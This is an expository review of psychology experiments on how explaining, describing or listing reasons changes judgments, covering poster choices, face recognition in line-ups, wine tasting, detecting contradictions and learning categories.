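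Dijkstra (2012), in *Intuition Versus Deliberation*, tested the effect of attending to parts without asking for reasons. Students looked at large letters made of small ones and responded to either the large letter or the small ones. They then rated eight paintings, four from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Dijkstra paired each painting from one museum with each from the other and counted in how many of the 16 pairs a student rated the Museum of Modern Art painting higher. Students who had attended to the large letters averaged 12.0, and those who had attended to the small ones averaged 10.2. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so it is only weak evidence that attending to parts worsens judgment.

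### Whether the first attitude came back

Wilson and colleagues propose that the women's original attitudes returned. Writing reasons on the day of the experiment made certain features stand out, and the women chose posters based on those features. People don't keep listing reasons each time they look at a poster on their wall, so over the following weeks those features stood out less and the women went back to their usual way of judging pictures, by which the cat poster was a poor choice.

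The call could not directly test whether the women's old order of preference had come back, because they did not rate all five posters again. The researchers also had not measured attitudes before the women listed their reasons, and inferred them from the control group.

An indirect test of this account is whether the women who had listed reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied. They were, with an average of −0.45 on the five questions. But the caller had reached only six of them, and only one woman in the control group had taken a humorous poster, which is too few for a comparison. Perhaps people tire of a humorous poster after three weeks, whether or not they have analysed it.

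The women were randomly assigned to list reasons or not, but each chose her own poster, so those who took a cat may have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, someone who is easily swayed by her own list might also tire of things quickly.

The women who listed reasons and still took an art poster fit the account less well. Wilson and colleagues write that there is no reason to expect them to be unhappy with their choice, yet these fourteen women averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the women in the control group who took an art poster. They also account for most of the overall difference between the groups, which would have shrunk by only about a quarter if the six owners of humorous posters had been no unhappier than these fourteen.

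If these women had returned to an original liking for Monet, they should have been about as satisfied as the control group. Self-selection doesn't obviously explain their lower satisfaction either, because before taking their posters home they had rated them higher than the control group did (8.5 against 7.9). Listing reasons may have led some women to switch between the Monet and the Van Gogh, although each poster's share of the art choices was almost the same in both groups. The groups are small, so the difference could also be noise. The evidence that listing reasons lowered satisfaction is therefore better than the evidence that it did so by leading women to choose the wrong poster.

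An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by having only some people list reasons, giving everyone a poster at random, and asking them all to rate the whole set again a month later. If people simply tire of humorous posters, those who own one should lose interest in it whether or not they listed reasons.

### Merits that are easy to put into words

The researchers chose humorous posters that most students did not much like but could easily praise, which largely determined the direction of the effect. If the popular poster had been easy to praise and the unpopular one hard to praise, listing reasons might have led more women to choose the popular one.

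Wilson and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They argue that reasons change an attitude only when they conflict with it, so a person who says she likes a painting for its nice colours will go on liking it, even if the colours had nothing to do with her reaction. They also expect that giving reasons does little harm with something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those are probably the real reasons.

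Poems are at the other extreme. Dijkstra had students rate four prize-winning published poems and four from an amateur website, and scored the ratings on the same 16-point scale used for the paintings. Students who rated the poems intuitively averaged 8.2, while those who first spent a minute on each poem listing what determined its quality averaged 5.2.

Rating the poems at random would give an average of about 8. The students who listed reasons tended to rate the amateur poems above the published ones, so they were not just judging more erratically. Amateur verse may be easier to praise, as the cat posters were. But the intuitive group did no better than chance, so there was no evidence of good taste in poetry that listing reasons could have impaired.

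### Thinking without giving reasons

Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people focused on how they felt about something without saying why. This did not disrupt their attitudes as analysing reasons did. McGlone and colleagues found that description alone changed a judgment, which suggests that it may also matter that people in the earlier experiments said nothing about the object.

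Thinking carefully about posters also seems harmless when nobody asks for reasons. In *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* (Giblin, Morewedge and Norton, 2013), 133 students each received one of five posters. Some thought carefully until they had identified their favourite, some let their minds wander until a poster came to mind, and the rest were given one at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average liking for the poster was 5.69 among careful thinkers, 5.67 among mind wanderers and 4.01 among those who had no choice.

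This does not contradict the earlier study. The students rated their posters within minutes, when the women in Virginia were also pleased with theirs. The researchers had also picked five posters that were about equally attractive on average, so there was no generally unpopular one that careful thinkers could persuade themselves to choose. In another poster experiment, by Dijksterhuis and van Olden, people who chose immediately seem to have been no more satisfied than those who thought consciously first, according to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014).

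In another study reported by Wilson and colleagues, people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, and their attitudes changed about as much as after a single session. The researchers also point out that some attitudes are worth disrupting, such as racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking.

### Knowledge of art

Listing reasons might change people's judgments less when they know a subject well, because most of the reasons they could give support the same judgment. Wilson and colleagues tested this by dividing the women according to how many art courses they had taken. Among women with fewer courses, those who listed reasons rated the art posters lower than the control group did (5.6 against 7.4) and the humorous posters higher (6.1 against 3.6). Both differences were small among women with more courses. The more knowledgeable women also gave more consistent reasons about the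 art posters, with 80 percent supporting the same judgment, compared with 65 percent for the others.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only 35 women split into four groups, because the first eight women had not answered the question about art courses. The difference between more and less knowledgeable women was not statistically significant for the ratings (p = 0.10) or for later satisfaction (p = 0.14), and knowledge had no detectable effect on which posters they chose.

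Other studies also support the idea. McGlone and colleagues found that giving reasons lowered novices' ratings of abstract art but left experts' ratings unchanged. Dijkstra also describes a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, in which analysing reasons weakened the link between dating couples' feelings and whether they later broke up, but only for couples together for less than about five months.

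There is also evidence that giving reasons harms the judgment of experienced people more. The basketball fans who gave reasons made worse forecasts even though they considered themselves experts. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals, concluded that they recognise familiar patterns without being able to describe them. Asking such people for reasons could distract them from recognising these patterns.

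Dijkstra tried to reconcile the two views by separating experience from formal knowledge. Novices, who have neither, judge poorly whether or not they give reasons, while experts have both and can explain their judgments without making them worse. The people at risk are those in between, who have seen enough art to have good intuitions but lack the concepts to explain them.

In one test, 127 people rated the museum paintings either intuitively or after giving reasons. In another, music students and other students judged four recordings of the same Beethoven passage, which Dijkstra scored from 0 to 6.

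| Group | Paintings, intuitive | Paintings, reasons | Piano, intuitive | Piano, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 9.1 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Intermediates | 10.6 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Experts | 11.6 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Giving reasons lowered accuracy most among the intermediates in both tests, but the effect was only borderline in each (p = 0.059 and p = 0.045), and neither test showed that the groups responded differently from one another. A pooled analysis found a larger effect among intermediates, but it included a third experiment that used the letter task instead of asking for reasons. The novices were also close to chance, about 8 for the paintings and 3 for the piano, so they had little accuracy to lose.

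The theory is also flexible about who counts as an intermediate. Dijkstra puts Wilson's less knowledgeable students in this group because they had presumably seen posters before, and argues that nobody can be a true expert at predicting football matches because too many things affect the result. Sorting people this way after the results are known makes almost any finding fit the theory. Even in the painting test, Dijkstra divided the students into novices and intermediates by their stated interest in modern art, which correlated only 0.49 with how often they visited art museums.

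## Describing a face before recognising it

The students in the poster study explained why they liked something, but describing a thing without giving reasons can also affect a later judgment. People who describe a face are sometimes worse at recognising it afterwards, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. The term also covers the same effect with colours, voices and wines. Recognition is easier to score than liking, because a witness's choice from a line-up is either right or wrong.

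### The filmed bank robbery

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short film of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes of unrelated work, some spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the control group listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight men. They could pick one or say that the robber was not there, although he always was. In the control group 64 percent picked him, compared with 39 percent of those who had described him, according to Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. (This is Brent Wilson, not the Wilson of the jam and poster studies.)

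In another of the original experiments, people described the robber directly after the film and then did something else for ten minutes before the line-up. In the control group, 71 percent identified the robber correctly, compared with 49 percent of the describers.

The 1990 paper also tested things that are easier or harder to put into words. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, summarise the results. Describing a colour made people worse at recognising it, as with faces, but putting spoken statements into words slightly improved recognition of them. People who pictured the face again, without describing it, recognised it as well as the control group did. So going back over a memory is not harmful in itself. The harm seems to arise when people put into words something that words capture badly. A written version of a sentence keeps nearly everything that matters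 about it, whereas "white, brown hair, dark eyes" might fit every man in the line-up. (Researchers have since given a version of the face task to AI models.)

### Thirty-one laboratories

Later studies tended to find smaller effects than the first ones. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the robbery experiment in many laboratories, which all registered their plans in advance, to get a dependable estimate. Schooler supplied the original film and photographs. Thirty-one laboratories took part in the first round, each aiming for at least 50 people per group. The analysis included only white participants aged 18 to 25, because the robber was white and describing a face may harm recognition less when the face is of another race. The control group listed countries and capitals, and everyone did a crossword during the waiting time.

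The organisers had meant the first round to repeat the experiment in which people waited 20 minutes and described the robber just before the line-up. But the protocol accidentally swapped the two tasks, so people described him directly after the film and then worked on the crossword for 20 minutes. One of the laboratories noticed the mistake. Before anyone had analysed the first round, the organisers decided to run a second one in the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories completed it. The organisers treated the first round as a repeat of the other original experiment, though with a wait of 20 minutes instead of ten.

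| | Described directly after the film | Described 20 minutes after the film |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Picked the robber, control | 55% | 54% |
| Picked the robber, described him | 51% | 38% |
| Pooled difference, in percentage points | −4.0 | −16.3 |
| 95% interval | −7.2 to −0.9 | −20.5 to −12.1 |
| Difference in the 1990 experiment | −22 | −25 |

In each round, the differences between laboratories were no larger than chance would produce. All 22 laboratories in the second round found that describers did worse, by between 11 and 29 points. In the first round, no single laboratory could rule out an effect of zero, and ten found that describers did slightly better. Pooling the first-round results shows a small effect, although counting significant results would have made that round look like a complete failure to replicate.

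The second round therefore supports the original finding, with an effect about two-thirds as large. The first round suggests that the 22-point estimate from the corresponding 1990 experiment was far too high. That estimate was always imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 0.8 to 44 points, which implies groups of only about 40 people.

Alogna and colleagues recalculated the result of an earlier meta-analysis of line-up studies (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) on their own scale and got about 12 points. Those studies used various delays, which may be why their average falls between the results of the two rounds. The average may also be too high, because the studies reported more statistically significant results than one would expect from their small samples.

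### How long people wait before describing

Swapping the tasks meant that people in the second round waited longer between the film and the description, but less time between the description and the line-up. It matters which delay is responsible. If describing a face harms recognition only when a line-up follows at once, it should rarely affect real cases, because the police seldom take a description minutes before a line-up. If it does harm whenever the description comes late, it could affect most cases, because witnesses seldom describe a criminal immediately.

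In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023) varied the wait before the description in two online experiments, with 4,501 and 3,174 American adults. These were the differences between describers and controls, in percentage points:

| Minutes between film and description | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in correct picks | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −8 | −7 | −6 |

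The effect was about as large at 15 minutes, with a five-minute break before the line-up, as at 20 minutes, with no break, so it does not seem to require an immediate line-up. Writing for one minute did about as much harm as writing for five.

Protzko and colleagues conclude that the effect rises abruptly between 12 and 14 minutes, and suggest that memory may be especially open to interference then. The data are too noisy to establish this. Each difference has a standard error of nearly three points, and a straight line, with the harm growing by about half a point per minute, passes within roughly one standard error of all seven differences. They found that a curve fitted better than a line, but their test treated the seven averages as exact.

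The effects were also much smaller than the 16 points found in the laboratories. Only about 30 percent of the online control group picked the robber, compared with 54 percent in the laboratories, so many online participants may not have remembered his face well enough for describing it to make their recognition much worse.

### Worse memory or more caution

Describers and controls also made different mistakes. When participants in the 2014 replication failed to pick the robber, controls were more likely than describers to have picked an innocent man, by about 12 percentage points in the first round and 15 in the second. Describers were more likely to have said that the robber was not there. Because he was in every line-up, greater caution could only reduce correct identifications. In a real line-up, the suspect may be innocent, and caution then makes a false identification less likely.

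Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore repeated both versions of the experiment and added line-ups without the robber. When the description came 20 minutes after the film, 38 percent of describers picked him from a line-up that included him, compared with 62 percent of the control group. Describers were more cautious, rejecting line-ups more often whether or not he was in them, but caution explains only some of the drop. Describing raised wrong rejections, when he was present, from 21 to 41 percent, but raised correct rejections, when he was absent, only from 48 to 58 percent.

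They separated the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell a guilty man from an innocent one from how readily they pick anybody. The calculation is simplest for a "showup", in which the witness sees a single photograph and says whether it is the robber. Let H be the share of people who say yes to the robber, and F the share who say yes to an innocent man. Then

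d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A person who says yes less often to everyone lowers both H and F, and d′ can stay the same. It falls only if the person has become worse at telling the two men apart. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes ran two showup experiments with about 1,200 students each. The values of d′ below follow from their overall rates.

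| Description | Group | Said yes to the robber | Said yes to an innocent man | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the film | Control | 65% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Directly after the film | Described him | 57% | 18% | 1.09 |
| 20 minutes after the film | Control | 68% | 25% | 1.14 |
| 20 minutes after the film | Described him | 43% | 17% | 0.78 |

Describing the robber straight away made people more cautious, but no worse at telling him from an innocent man. The small rise in d′ is well within chance. Describing him later made them more cautious and less accurate. The line-up experiments showed the same pattern, with a significant loss of accuracy only after a late description. An early description may therefore leave recognition unharmed, even though it lowers the number of correct picks.

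Describing the robber late also had little effect on the accuracy of witnesses who were sure of their choice. Among highly confident picks of a suspect from the line-ups, 91 percent were correct in the group that had described him late and 95 percent in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Describing him mainly reduced the number of people who picked him.

### Three explanations

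*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews three accounts of verbal overshadowing. The first is that the content of the description alters the memory of the face. A witness who wrote "thin nose" looks for a thin nose in the line-up, even if the robber's was ordinary. The second is that describing a face shifts people into processing it feature by feature, although they normally recognise faces as wholes. The third is that describing a face makes people less willing to pick anyone, perhaps because they notice how hard the face is to describe.

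In their simplest versions, the three accounts make different predictions.

| Test | Contaminated memory | Feature-by-feature processing | More caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face the person did not describe | No harm | Harm | Fewer picks, right or wrong |
| Having to pick someone | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Doing an unrelated task after describing | Harm remains | Harm may fade | No clear prediction |
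| Writing a less accurate description | More harm | No more harm | No more harm |

Some of the evidence for contamination comes from studies that pushed people to write more than they remembered. Meissner and colleagues found the strongest effect when people had to fill 25 lines, even if they felt they were guessing. Finger and Pezdek found that people who described the face in special detail made more mistakes in their descriptions, and that those who made more mistakes were worse at recognising the face. But filling 25 lines is hard and could make people less confident, so the result from Meissner and colleagues is also consistent with people becoming more cautious.

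Several other studies found no relationship between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it. Schooler stresses this in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002). He also stresses that the harm can spread to faces people didn't describe. In one experiment, people who saw a man's face and a woman's face and described only one became worse at recognising both. In another, describing a car impaired memory for a face, and mistakes in the description can hardly have altered that memory.

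The original experiments also make it unlikely that describing a face erases the visual memory of it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, point out that the description did less harm when people had less time to recognise the face, and less time would not restore an erased memory. The visual memory more likely survives and competes with the verbal one, which takes slightly longer to have an effect.

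Macrae and Lewis tested the second account without asking anyone to describe a face. They showed people the same robbery film, then gave them the task Dijkstra later used with paintings, in which large letters are made of small ones. People who named the large letters then identified the robber more often than a control group did, and people who named the small letters identified him less often. Attending to parts can therefore harm recognition, but the experiment does not show that describing a face makes people attend to parts. Chin and Schooler noted that surprisingly little research had tried to measure this shift in attention directly. They suggested testing whether people are more likely to notice the small letters just after describing a face.

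The second account does explain why the harm can fade. Finger found that listening to music or working on a maze after describing a face removed the effect, which could mean these activities returned people to their usual way of seeing. The small effect in the first round of the 2014 replication also fits this account, because people did a 20-minute crossword after the description. However, the contamination account can also explain the timing if late descriptions are worse.

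Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes found some evidence that descriptions written later are less useful. People who described the robber 20 minutes after the film used fewer words for features that distinguished him from the other men, such as his chin and cheeks. The researchers then gave 128 students who had not seen the film one description each and asked them to pick him out of eight photographs. Of those who read an early description, 14 percent succeeded, compared with 3 percent of those who read a late one, but that is only about nine people against two. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, so even the early descriptions were of little use to a stranger.

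Clare and Lewandowsky proposed that describing a face makes people more cautious about picking someone from a line-up. They had found that describers did better than controls when the robber was absent, and no worse when everyone had to pick someone. Other researchers have found that describing a face impairs recognition even when people have to choose, and the loss of d′ after a late description is hard to explain by caution. The line-up evidence best supports the view that describing a face makes people more cautious whether they do it early or late, and that a late description also impairs recognition in some other way. Protzko and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately by leaving out everyone who had said "not present", but their results were erratic, with a seven-point effect at 15 minutes and none at 20.

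It is less clear what the other impairment is. Its spread to faces that were not described suggests a change in processing, while the vaguer late descriptions suggest contamination. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the effect in 70 people who can form mental images but not in 61 who cannot. That would make sense if describing a face interferes with a mental picture of it, but with groups this small, an effect can easily be significant in one and not the other. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations. *When do words hurt?*, a later review, also proposes several processes, and reports that the demands of the final memory test can weaken or reverse the effect.

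### Red wine and expertise

If describing something impairs recognition because people perceive more than they can say, the effect should depend on how well they know the subject. Melcher and Schooler tested this with 107 people. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts were mostly professionals, such as retailers and competition judges, and the rest had taken several wine seminars.

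Each person tasted a red wine and then spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. Next they tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each was the original. The score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three, so 6 was perfect and 0 meant the person could not tell the original from the others.

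Only the intermediates did significantly worse after describing the wine. Describing it made no difference to the experts, and the novices did somewhat better, though not significantly (p < 0.07). Melcher and Schooler explain this by the gap between what people can taste and what they can say. On their account, novices do neither well and experts do both well, but intermediates can taste more than they can describe. Intermediates who had done the crossword recognised the wine about as well as the experts who had, but they averaged only 1.9 points out of 4 on a quiz about wine, compared with the experts' 3.8. Dijkstra's later account of reasons and art also puts people with experience but little formal knowledge most at risk.

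More caution can't easily explain the result, because nobody could answer that the wine was absent. And if someone had become less sure of all four wines by the same amount, their score would not have changed.

The evidence is thin, however. The effect among intermediates appeared only in the first of two tasting rounds. In the second, those who described the wine improved by 2.8 points, and the pattern across the three groups was no longer significant. The main result therefore depends on one tasting by 43 people. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people who had done badly may have changed their approach, perhaps by learning to switch between their words and their memory of the taste. If so, the harm may disappear with very little practice.

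People also chose how much wine to drink and whether to study it, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Melcher and Schooler later avoided this problem by training people to recognise mushrooms. According to Chin and Schooler, describing a mushroom harmed recognition after training in perception, but improved it after training in concepts that people could put into words.

Attempts to extend the wine finding have had mixed results. Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tested 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who were not experts. The earlier finding suggested that describing a wine would make the regular drinkers worse at recognising it, but describing it seemed to help people, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) compared 24 experts with 24 novices. The experts were better at remembering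 wines and naming smells, but the two abilities were unrelated. Experts' vocabulary therefore does not seem to explain their better memory for wine, though it might still protect that memory from a bad description.

### Descriptions and reasons

People describing a face report what they perceived, while people analysing their reasons try to explain why they made a judgment. A witness who writes "square jaw" may be wrong about the jaw, but he does not have to explain his own thinking. A student who writes that she likes a poster for its colours may be wrong about why she likes it, even if she describes the colours correctly.

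Chin and Schooler nevertheless count the jam study as an example of verbal overshadowing. The two effects may well share a cause, since giving reasons and describing a face both favour whatever is easy to put into words. The spread of verbal overshadowing to faces that people had not described also resembles McGlone and colleagues' finding that talking about one abstract picture changed people's judgment of the next.

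But some explanations of the face results do not apply to the poster study. Everyone in that study took a poster home, so a greater willingness to answer "none of these" could not have changed which one they chose. Contamination would also work differently. A false detail about a robber's nose points a witness towards the wrong man because it conflicts with what the witness saw. A student can see the poster while she writes about it, so she doesn't have to remember what it looks like, but her reasons can still change how much she likes it.

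## Explaining a rule or a contradiction before judging it

Jams, posters and faces are hard to describe fully, so an explanation of a judgment about one is likely to leave something out. But explaining can also change a judgment when all the information is already in words, as when people decide whether two statements contradict each other or which category a described object belongs to. These tasks have right answers, and explaining sometimes makes people less accurate and sometimes more accurate.

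### Two statements that cannot both be true

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Hidden Conflicts*, tested whether people still notice a contradiction after explaining it. They used 12 pairs of events in a fixed template, according to Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, who later gave language models versions of this task and of the vehicle task described below. Here is an invented example that follows the template:

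> If someone exercises regularly, then it is always the case that their heart gets stronger.
>
> Someone exercised regularly, but it is not the case that their heart got stronger.

These statements cannot both be true. In the consistent version, the second statement is only that someone's heart did not get stronger. That fits the rule, because the person may not have exercised.

The participants had no expertise in logic. Some explained how two inconsistent statements could both be true and then judged whether the statements were consistent. Others judged first and explained afterwards. Those who explained first were significantly worse at judging consistency.

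Both groups explained and judged, so only the order differed, much as it does between explain-first and answer-first replies from a language model. The comparison may understate the effect of explaining first, because people who expect to explain a pair later can start thinking of an explanation before judging the pair.

Asking people to explain how both statements could be true implies that they can be, so participants might have called the pairs consistent just to go along with the experimenter. One of Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's five studies ruled this out. In two others, control groups decided which event in a pair was more surprising, or justified such a decision, and the effect did not appear. People therefore had to explain how the statements could fit together for the contradiction to become harder to notice, since thinking about the statements and giving reasons was not enough.

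Khemlani and Johnson-Laird think that explaining changes how people read the rule. The two readings in the example are:

- As written: everyone who exercises regularly gets a stronger heart.
- By default: everyone who exercises regularly gets a stronger heart, unless something interferes.

Someone who explains the pair might suggest that the person had heart disease. The statements then no longer conflict on the default reading, because heart disease is something that interferes. They still conflict as written, because "always" allows no exceptions.

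People seem to prefer revising a general claim to revising a particular fact. Walsh and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Changing Your Mind*, found that people did this when they explained an inconsistency. For example, they still accepted that a person had exercised, but no longer believed that the general claim about exercise always held.

Whether this counts as a worse judgment depends on the question. Outside a logic test, few people who say that exercise always strengthens the heart mean to include every possible illness, so a listener who allows for exceptions has probably understood them correctly. *Explanatory Reasoning*, a summary of this research by the group that did it, accepts that the habit helps people make sense of ordinary generalisations, but adds that an explanation, true or false, can hide an inconsistency. An accountant who thinks of an innocent reason why two records disagree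 may stop treating the disagreement as a problem without checking the reason.

### Vehicles for hot and cold climates

Explaining a contradiction made people loosen a rule to fit an exception. Explaining can also make people hold on to a rule despite its exceptions, as Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, found when 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". These are four of the vehicles:

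| Category | Colour | Climate feature | Transmission | Seats | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dax | Blue | Drives on glaciers | Manual | Cloth | Two |
| Dax | Red | Heavily insulated | Manual | Vinyl | Four |
| Kez | Cyan | Drives in jungles | Manual | Vinyl | Four |
| Kez | Lime | Used on safaris | Automatic | Vinyl | Two |

Transmission, seats and doors did not help learners tell a Dax from a Kez. Learners could either memorise the ten colours, each of which belonged to one vehicle, or notice that a Dax suits cold climates and a Kez suits hot ones. In half of the conditions, the researchers swapped the climate features of one Dax and one Kez, chosen at random in every round. The climate rule then worked for only eight of the ten vehicles, so learners had to use the colours to classify every vehicle correctly.

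In each round, learners classified ten vehicles. After classifying each one, they saw its correct category and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. During that time, one group explained aloud why the vehicle might be a Dax or a Kez, and the other said aloud whatever they were thinking. Learners continued until they classified all ten correctly in a round or had completed 15 rounds.

When the rule had exceptions, 52 percent of those who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. Those who explained were slightly faster when the rule had no exceptions, but the difference was not significant.

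The 52 percent may understate how well the explainers did. A learner who followed the climate rule throughout would get eight vehicles right in every round, which is fairly good, but would still count as never having learned the categories.

In a later test, people classified single features. Whether or not the rule had exceptions, the explainers made fewer errors than the control group on climate features and more on colours. They had therefore learned something different, not simply less. The control group also talked while studying, so talking can't explain the difference.

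A second experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often donated to charity and which rarely did. For example, some learned that Laura, a 30-year-old science graduate on the East Coast with a dominating personality, rarely donates. Each individual had a unique name and picture. Age and personality each predicted donations, either perfectly or with two exceptions. One group explained each individual's behaviour while studying. The control group expected to explain it later, so both groups had reason to believe an explanation existed.

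Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns had no exceptions. When there were exceptions, the explainers made more errors, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54), and did especially badly on the exceptions. The gap was significant by the second of the five rounds and remained in the last, despite repeated correction.

Surprisingly, the explainers did no better than the control group on the individuals who fit the patterns. Williams and colleagues speculate that when an exception contradicted the age pattern, people switched to the personality pattern and back, rather than giving up on patterns and memorising names. The researchers could not check this against what people said, because a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings.

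Explaining weakened a rule in one line of research and entrenched it in the other, but people had different things to explain. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's studies, they had to explain the exception itself, whereas in the other studies most of the vehicles and donors fitted the pattern. A person who has explained six cold-climate vehicles in the same way can reuse that explanation for the seventh. In both cases, people preferred an account that made sense of what they had to explain, and they lost track of a detail that did not fit it.

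### When the pattern is real

The same preference for broad patterns helps when there is a pattern to find. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) also taught people new categories. Those who explained were more likely to discover a pattern that covered a broad range of examples, even when another pattern was easier to notice.

The vehicle experiment tested people mainly on vehicles and features they had already studied, which favours memorising. If they instead had to classify ten new vehicles in new colours, and the climate rule was still correct 80 percent of the time, someone who knew the rule would get eight right on average, while someone who had memorised only the old colours would have to guess and would average five. On this invented test, explaining would look like the better way to study, even though people had learned the same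 things.

Other experiments that Williams and colleagues review found a similar trade-off. Needham and Begg had people either explain or memorise the solutions to riddle-like problems. Explaining made people better at solving new problems of the same kind but worse at remembering the ones they had studied. Berthold and colleagues found that prompting students to explain concepts improved their grasp of the concepts but impaired their learning of procedures.

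Kuhn and Katz found a drawback to explaining that is harder to dismiss as a trade-off. After explaining causal claims, students were more likely to justify such claims by describing how the cause might work, and to ignore evidence about whether the cause and effect occurred together. A plausible mechanism can make a claim seem well supported even when the evidence is weak or contradicts it.

### Events that become more believable

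Explaining how an event might come about can also make people think it more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which participants read case histories of psychiatric patients. They then explained in writing why a particular event might have happened later in a patient's life, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought it more likely than people who had not.

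The researchers chose which event each person explained, and their choice was not evidence about the patient. If explaining an event makes people expect it, two people who read the same history can make different forecasts because they were arbitrarily assigned different events to explain. We can see this problem without knowing what happened to the patients.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this sort and proposed that people explain an event by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for what they know. In doing so, they interpret evidence in its favour, look for more supporting evidence, and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that treats the event as true should raise confidence in it, even if people only imagine the event. The more common account, according to Hirt and Markman, is that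 explaining an event makes reasons for it easier to remember, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the event is likely.

Probability theory shows what goes wrong when people ask only how well an event fits the evidence. Let H be the event and E the patient's history. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

Suppose that 1 percent of patients later join a volunteer programme. Of those who join, 60 percent have a history like this one, compared with 30 percent of those who don't. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that this patient will join is

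0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 0.006 / 0.303 ≈ 0.02

The history fits joining twice as well as it fits not joining, but the probability of joining is still only 2 percent. Someone who has just written a convincing account of how the patient's illness led to volunteering is likely to think much more about that fit than about how rarely patients volunteer. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that basketball fans who gave reasons made a similar mistake by neglecting how often the stronger team wins.

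Explaining one's own future is more complicated because the forecast can affect the outcome. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which people who explained why they might succeed at a future anagram task thought success more likely. The researchers also report that such explanations can change what people go on to do. Wilson and LaFleur's students, however, became more likely to predict an action but not more likely to perform it. An optimistic forecast that improves performance is at least partly right, so only the students' predictions clearly became less accurate.

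People can also keep believing in a relationship after learning that the evidence for it was made up. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Some participants wrote an explanation of the relationship. The researchers then revealed that the case studies were fictitious, but people continued to believe in the relationship. Anderson and colleagues attributed this partly to the explanations participants had formed.

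A participant might explain, for example, that cautious people hesitate in emergencies. That explanation doesn't mention either firefighter in the case studies, so it seems just as convincing after the case studies turn out to be fake. In a later study by Anderson, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

### Considering the opposite

If people neglect alternatives, they might do better when they have to think about one. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. One was about how people evaluate new evidence on a social issue they already have an opinion about, and the other was about how they test an impression of someone's personality.

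In the experiment on social issues, some participants were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Someone who called a study's methods sloppy would then have to check whether they objected to the methods or only to the conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. That instruction probably did little because people already believed they were being fair.

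Lord and colleagues asked people to consider an opposite possibility, which is less demanding than writing a full explanation for it. Other researchers have asked people to explain one outcome and then the other. This also reduces the effect of the original explanation, but most of the experiments offered only two outcomes. A person who has argued for both might give a middling forecast because she is averaging the two, is confused, or has thought more carefully, and the forecast alone can't show which.

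Hirt and Markman separated these possibilities by using events with more than two outcomes. For example, a child from a special education class joins an ordinary classroom, and the child's marks may rise, fall or stay the same. One person explains why the marks might rise and another why they might fall, and then both explain why the marks might stay the same.

| If people who explain two outcomes | Their forecasts should be | Their confidence should be |
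|---|---|---|
| Average the two | Higher for the person who explained a rise | High |
| Become confused | In the middle of the scale for both | Low |
| Imagine further outcomes and pick the easiest to imagine | The same for both, but not necessarily in the middle | High |

In their first two experiments, bias fell in every group that explained two outcomes, even when the two were not opposites. People also spontaneously considered outcomes they had not explained, which supports the third row. The remedy therefore seems to be considering a real alternative, which need not be the opposite outcome.

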